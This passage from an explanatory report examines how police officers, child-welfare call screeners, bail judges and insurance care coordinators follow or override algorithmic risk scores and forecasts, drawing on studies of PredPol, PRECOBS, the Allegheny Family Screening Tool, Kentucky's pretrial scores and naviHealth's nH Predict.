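The extra time could also burden residents. One Friday night, officers told about half a dozen children playing on a quiet street to go home because of a curfew. The observer noted that some people might see this as harassment, although the children were playing in a dark road. The study has no count of how many officers approved or objected, and some of them may have spoken differently because a researcher was in the back seat.

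### Burglary alerts in Germany and Switzerland

Police managers in Germany and Switzerland had even less control over whether patrols followed a forecast. *Criminal Futures* (Egbert and Leese, 2021) draws on three years of research into how police there used forecasting software. One widely discussed program, PRECOBS, looks for signs that a burglary will lead to others nearby within about 72 hours.

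A person checks the software's output before any patrol officer sees it. In one Swiss station, an officer reviewed the weekend's alerts and dismissed one because the break-in seemed to stem from relationship trouble rather than professional burglary. The officer then sent the remaining alerts to planners with maps and suggested measures. Someone at a desk, with access to the underlying reports, therefore had the power to override an alert before patrol officers decided for themselves whether to go.

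Police unions strongly opposed satellite tracking of patrols, which they regarded as spying on employees, and strict privacy laws made tracking even harder. Without it, nobody could check whether officers visited the areas named in alerts, so managers had to trust them. One manager complained that some officers accepted an alert, "put the handout in their back-pocket" and forgot about it. A shift supervisor was firmer, saying that an order to patrol an area was binding. Almost all the patrol officers Egbert and Leese interviewed said they visited the areas when they could.

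Officers had to put emergencies ahead of patrolling the areas where burglaries were forecast. An officer on the way to a robbery could not detour through one, and on a busy shift those areas might not be patrolled. Egbert and Leese conclude that a department may need more patrol staff to use the forecasts properly, although vendors and managers often present the software as a way to save resources.

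Officers also had little to gain from following an alert. One interviewee described preventive patrol as a "tedious activity". A senior officer said a patrol could spend three hours in a residential area and have nothing to show for it, while colleagues checking cars on a main road confiscated three driving licences. When burglaries did fall, the software could get the credit. These complaints concern how police departments measure success, and most would apply to any preventive patrol. Departments tried to persuade officers with information events and explanations of the method. One senior officer said that skeptical people needed to know why one area was riskier than another before they would patrol it.

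Officers who did follow alerts said they mostly patrolled as usual but paid more attention. They drove more slowly, turned down the radio or parked in the shadows to watch. Several officers treated Eastern European number plates as a reason to look more closely at a car, and Egbert and Leese warn that telling officers an area is risky could strengthen such prejudices. Police leaders said an alert did not give officers the right to check whomever they liked.

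### British plans for instructions by phone

Some British police wanted forecasts to work more like orders. Sandhu and Fussey (2020), in *The 'uberization of policing'?*, interviewed 40 members of four large police organisations in 2017 and 2019. One, a chief inspector, was helping to develop an app that would send officers to hotspots much as Uber sends drivers to passengers. An officer might receive an instruction to "conduct a foot patrol in this area for 20 minutes".

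The chief inspector and a software developer expected resistance, so they proposed turning compliance into a game. An officer would earn one point for reaching a hotspot and another for completing a task there, such as visiting a shop with a history of robberies. The force would publish the scores, and superiors would recognise the officers with the most points. This would make the advice a soft mandate, because an officer who used her own judgement instead would fall in the rankings even if she was right.

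Officers had two main objections. Many said they learned nothing new from the tools. A detective inspector who tried one for domestic violence said it mostly identified people and places she already had in mind. This is a reason not to buy a tool, but it isn't evidence that the tool is wrong. Officers also worried about bias. One pointed out that police disproportionately stopped young black men, so a program that used stop-and-search records would recommend targeting the same group again. This objection is about harm to the public, and a better app or a friendlier manager would not resolve it.

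The most sceptical officers said they would switch the tools off, or switch them on and rarely follow them. A force that counted activations would record compliance even if officers worked as before. However, these were statements of intent made while the tools were still on trial, and many of the interviewees were analysts, developers or managers. Some scepticism also came from above the lower ranks. The head of one digital policing unit wanted to train officers to question the forecasts and to let officers make the final decision.

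### Risk scores as a defence

Marciniak (2022), in *Algorithmic policing*, studied a mid-sized English force that had scored suspects and offenders since 2016. Its formula is

score = risk of reoffending × total harm of past offences.

A decision tree, a simple form of machine learning, estimates the risk from the number, type and timing of a person's offences over the previous two years. The force gives each type of crime a harm value, such as 100 for murder and 40 for burglary, adds up the values over the person's criminal career, and multiplies the total by the risk. In an invented example, the tree gives a burglar with three offences a risk of 0.5 and a murderer with one offence a risk of 0.1. The burglar scores 0.5 × 120 = 60 and the murderer 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the burglar ranks higher on the list.

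Officers could look up the case files behind a score and decide not to act on it. In one case, a woman's score had risen because police had arrested her in a murder inquiry along with more than 20 other people, none of whom they charged. Officers read the background and took her off their list. In another, a high score led officers to look again at a dispute between two brothers. They found that one brother's history made his threat more serious than it had seemed, and they put much stricter safeguards in place.

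The scores made decisions easier to defend. An officer who left a high-scoring person alone could show that the team had looked at the file and made a choice. But a chief inspector feared that after a tragedy someone would say, "It was there. Why didn't you do it?" No rule required officers to follow the scores, but in practice they needed a reason to ignore one, which made the advice close to a default.

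Officers still had a lot of discretion, partly because they could not deal with everyone on the list. The chief inspector said he had no policy for choosing between people with high scores and relied on gut instinct, trying to manage perhaps the top one or two. Marciniak warns that when support services are short of money, police may respond to a high score with arrests and court orders instead of help with housing or addiction. The study draws on seven interviews from 2018, mostly with enthusiastic users, so other officers may have found the scores less helpful or more threatening.

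Unlike Philadelphia's dedicated officers, the European officers could fit a forecast around their other work, quietly ignore it or cite it in support of a decision. This may explain why their complaints sound milder than the anger in Philadelphia, though the Philadelphia officers also had to listen to calls they could not answer.

### What patrols in the boxes did to crime and arrests

Ignoring a forecast does little harm if the forecast is useless, but it can leave people unprotected if patrols in the right places prevent crime. Jabri (2021), in *Algorithmic Policing*, tested this in an unnamed American city of more than a million people. Its police used PredPol, which marked 24 boxes in each district for every shift. The department told patrols to go to the boxes between calls and patrol there as usual.

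In November 2019 the department added home and commercial burglary to the crimes that PredPol used for its daytime forecasts, which changed the boxes. PredPol kept calculating boxes from the old list of crimes but stopped sending them to officers. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers had received with boxes that were chosen the same way but that officers never saw, while adjusting for recent crime and for the new boxes.

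Sending a box to officers reduced serious crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, nearly a third of the average of just over 9, but the 95 percent interval runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of nearly 6 incidents. Crime did not seem to move to neighbouring boxes. With 24 boxes in a district, this is about one serious crime prevented per district every two weeks of day shifts. A comparison of boxes just above and below the program's cut-off also showed a reduction.

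The effects on arrests were less consistent. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell in the boxes, while arrests of Black people showed no clear change. The difference between these effects was statistically significant only when Jabri included the surrounding boxes. Arrests of Black people in traffic incidents appeared to rise, and officers have much more choice about whom to stop for a traffic offence than about whether to respond to a robbery. Jabri found no clear racial difference for serious property crime. The Los Angeles study that found no significant difference in minority arrests compared two sets of patrolled boxes, so these findings do not contradict it.

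The city did not track its patrol cars, so Jabri measured the effect of telling officers where to go, whether or not they went. Reports of gunfire rose in the boxes, which Jabri takes as a sign that police were there, but this evidence is indirect. If officers skipped many of the boxes, the benefit and harm of each visit may both have been larger than estimated.

These results give some support to both the managers and the sceptical officers. An officer who ignored every box out of pride in her own knowledge would probably have failed to prevent some crimes. One who worried that the boxes would lead to unequal treatment had reason to. A department could address that worry by limiting minor traffic stops in the boxes while keeping the police presence that seems to deter serious crime.

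### Use and bans since 2025

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has barred police in member states from using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use software to support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. The ban generally doesn't cover maps of where burglaries are likely, so German police can still use programs like PRECOBS. The act does not bind police forces in Britain, Switzerland or the United States.

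Police had already given up several systems for other reasons. Kent Police in England did not renew its PredPol licence after an early trial, according to Sandhu and Fussey. Marciniak lists five prominent programs for scoring individuals in Britain and the United States, four of which had closed by 2022 because of civil-rights concerns, poor results or the difficulty of maintaining them. Others survived under new names. ShotSpotter bought HunchLab from Azavea in 2018 and renamed it ShotSpotter Missions. British police leaders made risk scores part of their national digital strategy for 2020 to 2030.

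The ride-alongs and interviews in Philadelphia, Germany, Switzerland and Britain all took place between 2015 and 2020, so they cannot show how officers have responded to the European ban or whether officers would trust forecasts from newer software more.

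## Child-abuse call screeners and bail judges whose overrides were measured

Police departments rarely recorded why officers ignored a forecast, so nobody could tell how often the officers were right. Better records exist for staff who screen child-abuse calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and for American judges who set bail. Both groups may override an algorithm's recommendations, and researchers have compared their choices with those recommendations. When a software fault produced wrong scores, the call screeners made up for many of the errors. But in one city, most judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm than they would have done by following it.

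### How Allegheny County scores a call

The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, takes reports from teachers, relatives and others. Staff decide which reports to "screen in", or send for investigation. They must screen in some, including those about bodily injury or sexual abuse. The rest mostly concern neglect, which can mean anything from poor hygiene to inadequate housing. In an Associated Press investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center, Erin Dalton, director of the county's Department of Human Services, defended using an algorithm for these calls. She said workers shouldn't have to make 14,000 to 16,000 such decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information".

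The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a machine-learning model, in August 2016. Its developers built it from nearly 77,000 past reports and about 800 items of government data, according to a review of the research by the county's own Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). The data cover both the adults and the children in a report and include earlier contact with child welfare, criminal records and use of public mental-health services.

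For each child, the first version predicted the chance that the county would place the child in foster care within two years if it investigated, and the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if it didn't. The software turned each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and showed staff only the highest score for anyone in the household. The county later dropped the prediction of another report because a family can attract repeated reports for reasons other than serious abuse.

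A call screener talks to the caller, searches the records, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor then makes the final decision. In the tool's first version, a foster-care score of 18 or more put a "mandatory screen-in" label on the report. The label applied to about a quarter of the children in cases where staff had a choice. This was a soft mandate, because a supervisor could still close the case through an override process. Only closing a high-scoring case required this extra step, which makes sense under the override rule if missing serious abuse does more harm than an unnecessary visit.

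The county has since added a default of closing the case when the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven. Investigation is now the default when the score is 18 to 20 and any child in the household is under 16. In both situations, staff see a "low-risk" or "high-risk" label instead of a number. Supervisors can override either default and, according to the county, regularly do. Investigators never see the score.

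### When the scores were wrong

After the launch, a database fault sent some facts about families to the model as zeros, so a parent with a long history of investigations could look like someone with none. Most of the scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions on 11,802 reports.

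The tool clearly changed which reports staff chose to investigate. They investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after the launch, probably because the county investigates as many as it has staff for. But among reports with a correct foster-care score of 18 or more, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

The screeners didn't follow the scores blindly, though. They investigated 66 percent of all reports that carried the mandatory label, and 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake. A hard mandate would have required investigating all the mislabelled reports, including the 43 percent that the screeners did not investigate.

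Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families with understated scores and for only 15 percent of the others. Investigators don't see the score, so their decisions are good evidence that the staff were right to worry, though not fully independent evidence, because investigators may have relied on the same family history.

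De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this success. Staff could still open the original records, which clearly showed the missing facts. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The software showed a score without an explanation, and a neat summary of the wrong facts might have discouraged them from looking further. Staff hired after 2016 might have been less likely to notice the fault, because they would have had less practice reading the records without a score.

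Reports that should have carried the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score staff saw, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. This is reassuring about staff's judgement, but it raises doubts about how much the label influenced them. The fault may have mostly affected families whose history was so striking that no score would have changed the decision.

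The study tested whether staff could cope with a broken tool. It is weaker evidence that they could improve on a working one, because it mainly compared their decisions with the score the algorithm should have given. The county's impact evaluation, which compared decisions with later events, found more modest benefits from the tool. Decisions to investigate became more accurate, but decisions to close a case may have become slightly less so. Part of the improvement faded over time, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023).

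### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Critics of the tool feared that it would direct even more investigations at Black families. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the decisions of staff using the tool with a rule of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. The rule would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated, compared with 9 points under the staff's decisions.

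The county then sent the researchers better data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reported in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* that the gaps shrank but the pattern held. The table uses their corrected figures. Its last row shows a stricter automatic rule that would investigate only the children with a mandatory label.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) | Ratio |
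|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 1.18 |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 1.16 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 1.36 |
| Tool alone, mandatory label only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 | 1.56 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the tool, because investigating everyone who scores above 15 would lead to many more investigations than the county could handle. The stricter rule has a smaller gap in points but a higher ratio. Under either rule, removing the staff's discretion would have made the decisions more unequal.

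Staff do not seem to have achieved this by adjusting for race. Cheng and colleagues, who observed and interviewed them, concluded that they considered each report as a whole and allowed for factors the tool couldn't include. A gap between groups is not necessarily unfair, since children in one group may be in more danger on average. But scores based on past contact with government agencies can be high because a family has had more of that contact, even if the child is in no more danger.

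Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan found in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2023) that introducing the tool reduced racial disparities. According to the county's summary, the gap among the highest-scoring reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 points. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool, so they have an interest in the result, though a journal accepted a revised version of the study (2026) after review.

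The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff before and after they had the tool, while Cheng and colleagues compared staff who had the tool with the tool on its own. Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked at families with similar scores. Black children more often have high scores, and staff began to investigate more high-scoring reports. That would have widened the overall gap even as staff treated similar families more equally, which may be why the first two rows of the table are so close. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, also found that giving workers access to an algorithm reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. These findings support giving staff a score, but not taking the decision away from them.

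The correction reversed another result. In the first analysis, the tool alone was accurate for 51.0 percent of children, and staff using the tool were accurate for 46.5 percent. In the corrected analysis, the figures were 48.4 percent for the tool and 50.4 percent for staff. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think either can be called more accurate. A county that had banned overrides because of the first figures would have relied on a difference that disappeared when the data were cleaned.

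### What the call screeners thought of the tool

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors at the county's office. The tool had been in use for about five years but still caused tension for many of them.

Part of the problem was that, despite training, the screeners could not say which facts went into the score or how much each one counted. Some ran the tool again with slightly different data to see what changed, and one asked a researcher to explain it. Those who reran it seem to have been experimenting out of curiosity or frustration, unlike the caseworkers in Wisconsin, who altered entries to get the payment they wanted. Not knowing what a score already included probably made the screeners' overrides worse.

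Some interviewees felt pressure to follow the tool's recommendations, and some were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree. They also felt that managers discounted their feedback. Interviews with 13 people can't show how common these reactions were, and the overrides in De-Arteaga and colleagues' data show that workers could often resist the pressure.

Screeners were also assessing something different from what the tool predicts. The tool predicts foster care up to two years ahead, while a screener listening to a worried teacher wants to know whether the child is safe now. A report about a broken heater may need a quick response even if nobody would ever remove the children. Stapleton and colleagues compare judging workers by the tool's predictions to scoring a player at "a game they are not actually playing". This is a fair objection to the accuracy figures, but it also makes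 overrides hard to check, because almost any decision can be justified by some other aim.

The county views the tool more favourably. Its review of the research concludes that staff use the tool prudently and that it has improved decisions, and attributes much of the distrust to misunderstanding. The review accepts that screeners knew too little about how the tool calculates scores. Better training might help them understand it, but would not give them more say over the rules.

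### Where the tool stands now

Allegheny County DHS says on an undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, that the tool is in use and supports professional judgement without replacing it. The county has helped other places that were considering similar tools. By 2024, Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties were among those using them.

Oregon, by contrast, dropped a tool inspired by Allegheny's after US Senator Ron Wyden raised concerns about racial bias, as PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* reported. The state replaced it with Structured Decision Making, a checklist that workers fill in themselves. This may not have been an improvement, judging by a California study that compared a model like Allegheny's with a Structured Decision Making checklist. Of the 7 percent of children the model rated most at risk, about 75 percent later entered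 foster care, compared with 50 percent of the 7 percent the checklist rated most at risk.

In 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a disabled couple who say the county took their child because of their disabilities. The couple are suing people, not the algorithm, but NCCPR (2026), a campaign group that opposes such tools, expects a trial to examine the tool as well if the two sides don't settle.

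### Kentucky's required risk scores

Bail decisions determine whether someone waits for trial at home or in jail. A judge can release a defendant on a promise to return, or require a deposit that the defendant loses if they don't return. People who can't pay stay in jail, although no court has convicted them. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be rearrested before the trial.

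In Kentucky the score came from a simple points checklist, not from machine learning. Judges could already look at it if they wanted to. In June 2011 a state law known as House Bill 463 required them to consider it and made release without a money payment the recommended default for anyone with a low or moderate score. Judges could depart from the default but had to give a reason (Albright, 2019, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*). This made the law a soft mandate, and a fairly weak one, because a judge could override the default with a one-sentence reason.

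In the months after the law took effect, the share of defendants whom judges released without a money payment rose by 13 percentage points, according to a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, as reported by The Intercept (2020). The rise was larger for people with low or moderate scores. By the start of 2016, more than half of it had disappeared. Stevenson said that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

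The effect on detention was probably smaller than 13 points even at the beginning, because some of these defendants would have paid bail and been released anyway. Supporters of risk scores had expected a large and lasting fall in detention. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the disappointing results of such reforms largely to differences in how far judges complied.

Albright also found that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, so white defendants benefited more from the new default. Judges overrode recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. Cheng and colleagues note that the resulting decisions in Kentucky were more racially unequal than either the judges' earlier decisions or the algorithm's recommendations. In Allegheny County, by contrast, overrides made the tool's results more equal. Whether discretion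 reduces bias therefore seems to depend on who has it and what they use it for.

### How a recommendation shifts the blame

A score may influence a judge by providing information, while a recommendation may also provide an excuse. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright used the way the Kentucky law was introduced to separate these effects. Judges had the same information about risk before and after the change, but only some defendants had a recommendation of leniency.

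Two defendants can have nearly the same score, with one just inside the moderate category and the other just inside the high one. Before the law took effect, judges received no recommendation for either defendant, but afterwards they received one for the moderate-risk defendant. If judges then became more lenient towards that defendant alone, the recommendation must have caused the change, because what they knew about each defendant's risk had not changed.

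Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. If judges would otherwise have released 50 of 100 such defendants without requiring payment, they would release 65 to 70 after lenient recommendations. The recommendations probably had this effect because judges could deflect blame for a bad outcome by pointing out that the law made release the default.

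A recommendation can therefore change decisions without making anyone better informed, and the policy determines the direction of the change. Kentucky's default made leniency safer for judges, while Allegheny County's mandatory label makes it riskier for supervisors. An institution that chooses the default therefore has considerable power even if it leaves every decision to its staff.

Albright's data cover only 2011 to 2013, so they can't show whether this protection lasted. Stevenson's findings suggest it weakened. Judges may have found that voters and newspapers blamed them anyway, or they may have returned to old habits as the law grew familiar.

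### Outcomes that nobody sees

Courts, like child-welfare agencies, see only the results of the choices they made. If a judge detains a woman whom the algorithm would have released, nobody can know whether she would have come back to court. Researchers call this selective observation.

Not knowing what jailed defendants would have done if released can make a judge look better or worse than they are. Suppose an algorithm recommends release for 100 defendants. A judge releases 80 and overrides the algorithm to jail the other 20. Of the 80 released, 8 (10 percent) miss court or are rearrested. If 8 of the 20 in jail would have done the same, the judge has picked out people with a risk of 40 percent, and the overrides look useful. If only 2 would have, their risk was also 10 percent, and the judge could have done as well by choosing 20 people at random.

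The court's records for this judge can't distinguish the two possibilities, but other judges' records can help. Where courts assign cases more or less at random, every judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Suppose a very lenient colleague releases all 100 people in a similar group, and 16 of them miss court or are rearrested. The overrides of the stricter judge would then have prevented about

16 − 8 = 8

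failures, or 40 percent of the people in jail. If the colleague's total is 10, the overrides prevented only 2. Real judges almost never release everyone, so researchers have to estimate what would happen if they did from the differences between strict and lenient judges. The answer is less certain than a direct count, but much better than looking only at the people each judge chose to release.

The problem is harder in child welfare. Foster care almost always follows an investigation, so if the county closes a case without investigating, the child may be in danger and the data may never show that closing the case was a mistake. An investigation can also affect whether a child is removed, because it may lead to help that keeps the family together or to closer monitoring that turns up new reasons for removal. Finally, officials decide which children enter foster care, so if they are too quick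 to remove children from certain families, a tool that predicts removal will look accurate when it repeats their error.

One way round this is to use an outcome the agency doesn't control. In 2020, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues compared the Allegheny scores with hospital records of children's injuries, according to Child Welfare Monitor. Hospitals treat injured children whether or not the county has investigated their parents. But serious injuries are rare, and they are a poor measure of neglect, which most of the calls are about.

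### Why most judges' overrides did worse

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used such differences between judges to deal with selective observation. They studied bail decisions in one American city, with data that begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. When overriding the algorithm, 90 percent of judges did worse than it would have done. Most chose whom to override no better than chance. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm on accuracy and fairness.

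The better judges seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to have been less likely to overreact to striking events. For example, a good judge might release a man with several missed court dates after learning that his sister will now drive him to court. A weaker judge might start detaining people with low scores because somebody he released last week committed a violent crime. The researchers describe this evidence as suggestive, since nobody can observe a judge's reasoning directly.

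This is the strongest evidence in either setting for restricting overrides. A ban would have improved the decisions of nine judges in ten, but it would also have prevented the good overrides made by the rest. Those few judges would have to make many good overrides to make up for the poor ones made by the others.

The study also suggests the less drastic option of letting only the best judges override the algorithm. This would be difficult in practice because a court would need many cases to separate a skilled judge from a lucky one, and giving some judges less authority than their colleagues would meet fierce opposition. It might be easier to teach the others what the good judges do. A court could also ask judges to write down, when they override, what information they had that the algorithm lacked, which would at least reveal overrides made for no specific reason.

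The result is also limited because the study assessed overrides mainly by whether defendants misbehaved before trial. A judge may reasonably care about other things, such as a frightened victim or a defendant who would lose a job and a home after a week in jail. Those concerns could justify some overrides that look like mistakes, but they are a poor defence of overrides that are no better than random unless the judge can say which concern applied.

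### Why the call screeners did better

The most important difference is probably the kind of error each group faced. In Allegheny County, the database fault caused mistakes that call screeners could find by opening a file. The judges were overriding an algorithm that worked as intended, and its remaining mistakes were in predicting what defendants would do. Noticing that a family's record is missing is much easier than predicting whether a stranger will appear in court. If the county's tool had never malfunctioned, the screeners might have performed much more like the judges.

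The researchers also used different benchmarks. De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly compared decisions with a corrected score, while Angelova and colleagues estimated what defendants would have done. When Stapleton and colleagues compared Allegheny staff's decisions with later outcomes, the staff outperformed the tool by only two points, a result too fragile for the researchers to draw a conclusion from. So the gap between the two settings may be smaller than the main results suggest.

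Still, the screeners could ask callers further questions and learn facts that no database held. Similarly, in Colorado, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2023), whose work the county summarises, found that child-welfare staff relied less on an algorithm when they had better information from elsewhere. A second person also checked each of the screeners' recommendations, though often quickly. Kawakami and colleagues watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half, about one every six minutes.

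Judges and call screeners both get poor feedback on their decisions. A judge hears about it when someone she released commits a crime, but never learns which of the people she detained would have caused no trouble, and this can teach her to overreact. Call screeners have a similar problem, because the news covers tragedies that follow closed cases but not unnecessary investigations. However, screeners may hear when someone reports the same family again, and the county could tell them what investigators found. Regular reports of this kind might improve overrides more than either banning them or allowing them freely.

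Everyone in these studies could override the algorithm, so the researchers had to calculate what would have happened under a ban on overrides. A real ban might have led screeners to ask callers fewer questions and judges to pay less attention to defendants. The calculations also assume that the algorithm keeps working. The Allegheny fault shows why that is risky, because under a hard mandate the staff who noticed that a score looked wrong could have done nothing about it.

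### The power of a judge and of a call screener

Judges have far more protection from an algorithm than call screeners do. A bail judge has formal authority and doesn't need a manager's approval for a decision. Kentucky's lawmakers could require judges to give a reason for each override, but they depended on judges to take the requirement seriously, and much of the change had disappeared within five years. The foot-dragging that Brayne and Christin saw among court staff is easier for someone whose job doesn't depend on the people promoting the software.

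Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges in competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra detention seems to have protected the judges more than the public. The algorithm gave them a respectable justification for doing what was politically safe. A judge with a secure appointment has less need for such a justification, and might ignore an algorithm's recommendations for good or bad reasons with little risk.

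A call screener has much less formal power than a judge. She makes a recommendation, a supervisor decides, and the county sets the cut-offs and can change them without her agreement. Unlike a judge's, her dislike of a risk score is mostly a problem for her rather than for the people who introduced it. The screeners complained that managers discounted their feedback, which suggests that they had little influence over the tool's design even after five years of using it.

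A screener may have more authority than her job title suggests, because the supervisor knows the family mainly from her report and has only a few minutes to read it. If she thinks a high score is wrong, she can explain why in detail, and a busy supervisor has good reason to believe her. This depends on the supervisor's right to override. If the county removed that right for calls labeled mandatory, her report could no longer spare a family an investigation.

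Cheng and colleagues report that some critics fear the county will eventually automate these decisions to save money. County leaders say the county never uses the tool to replace staff decisions entirely. The screeners' best argument against automation is their record during the fault, when they compensated for errors that nobody had yet discovered. But it took a retrospective study to establish that record, and an employer that doesn't measure the value of its workers' overrides has little reason to keep paying workers to make them.

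## Care coordinators at naviHealth and a target for matching the prediction

Unlike Allegheny County's call screeners, naviHealth's care coordinators worked for an employer that made money when they followed the algorithm. The company manages nursing-home stays for American health insurers. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long each patient will need to stay. Coordinators could seek more days, but in 2023 naviHealth gave them a target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the estimate. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported this from internal documents, in an article reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

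### From prediction to payment decision

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people over 65. About half of those eligible choose Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer to cover them. Traditional Medicare typically pays for up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay, if the patient needs skilled care every day. Medicare Advantage insurers must cover the same services, but they can check whether a patient still qualifies, and they spend less when stays are shorter.

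In July 2019, UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, hired naviHealth to manage such stays. It bought the company in May 2020. Other insurers, including Humana, have used naviHealth.

The algorithm compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of 6 million past patients. The lawsuit described below calls it artificial intelligence, but such a comparison could use machine learning or simpler statistics. When STAT investigated in 2023, naviHealth had not published any study of the algorithm's accuracy.

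UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing with sworn statements from managers, gives the company's account of who does what:

1. nH Predict estimates the length of stay from details about the patient. In a case that STAT observed, a coordinator answered questions such as how much trouble a man in his 80s had eating with a spoon. The estimate was 17 days.
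2. The coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the estimate to help set a date for reviewing the case.
3. For the review, the coordinator collects records from the nursing home, then either authorises a longer stay or refers the case to a medical director, a doctor who works for naviHealth.
4. The medical director decides whether the patient still meets Medicare's criteria. Only a medical director can refuse payment.
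5. If the medical director refuses, the patient can appeal, and an outside contractor can overturn the decision.

About 1,500 coordinators review continuing stays, and naviHealth has the equivalent of about 122 full-time medical directors. UnitedHealth Group says the medical directors do not rely on nH Predict when they refuse payment, and that the tool is a guide for planning care. For example, a coordinator who knows roughly when a patient will go home can order safety equipment in time.

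At least one case is hard to reconcile with this account. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days. Records obtained by STAT show that a naviHealth medical director cited that figure in concluding that she no longer qualified. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress herself. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". The case predates UnitedHealth's purchase of naviHealth, so it doesn't show what the medical directors did afterwards.

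The prediction could affect who lost coverage even if every medical director ignored it. According to UnitedHealth, a case reaches a medical director only when a coordinator refers it. Pressure on coordinators to keep stays short could therefore lead to more referrals and more denials, although coordinators never deny coverage themselves.

### What 1 percent allows

The target for 2022 was to keep stays within 3 percent of the predicted days, and for 2023 it was "<1% overall". STAT saw the 2023 figure in a document listing one coordinator's performance goals and in a presentation to a larger group of staff. A naviHealth spokesperson did not dispute that the target existed.

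The target applied to a coordinator's patients as a group. If the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, together they could stay 101 days. The table shows how much extra time this leaves if every patient has a predicted stay of 20 days. The last row uses the 27 patients one coordinator had when STAT visited.

| Patients | Predicted days | Extra time at 3% | Extra time at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
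| 1 | 20 | 14.4 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 10 | 200 | 6 days | 2 days |
| 27 | 540 | 16.2 days | 5.4 days |

One extra day on a predicted 20-day stay exceeds the prediction by 5 percent. A coordinator could allow it and still meet the target only if four other patients with 20-day predictions left on the predicted day. Serious complications add far more days. LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes, told a Senate inquiry about a patient whose predicted stay was 13.2 days but who needed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that. Those 16 days would use up the whole allowance for 80 patients with predicted stays of 20 days.

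Patients who left early could make up for some of this. The 2023 goals counted "short stays", in which someone soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. This gave coordinators some room for judgement, though how much depended on luck. It also gave them a reason to hurry one patient home so that another could stay longer.

A target this narrow would be unreliable for judging individuals even if the algorithm were right on average. Suppose patients' real needs vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 8 days (an invented figure). Across 100 patients, the average would vary by chance with a standard error of

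8 ÷ √100 = 0.8 days.

The target allows an average of only 0.2 extra days per patient, so a coordinator who judged every case perfectly would miss it about 40 percent of the time. The company could learn something useful about its predictions by averaging the same measure over many thousands of patients.

Meeting the target is also weak evidence that the predictions are accurate. If staff work to get patients out by the predicted date, actual stays will be close to the predictions even when patients needed longer.

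### What coordinators risked

Former employees told STAT that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the target itself, because it comes from three people, two of them anonymous. The third, occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her in the spring of 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the one for length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so the target may not have been the main reason she was fired.

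The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that the company disciplined and fired employees who deviated from the predictions. The complaint cites STAT's article for this claim, so it isn't independent evidence.

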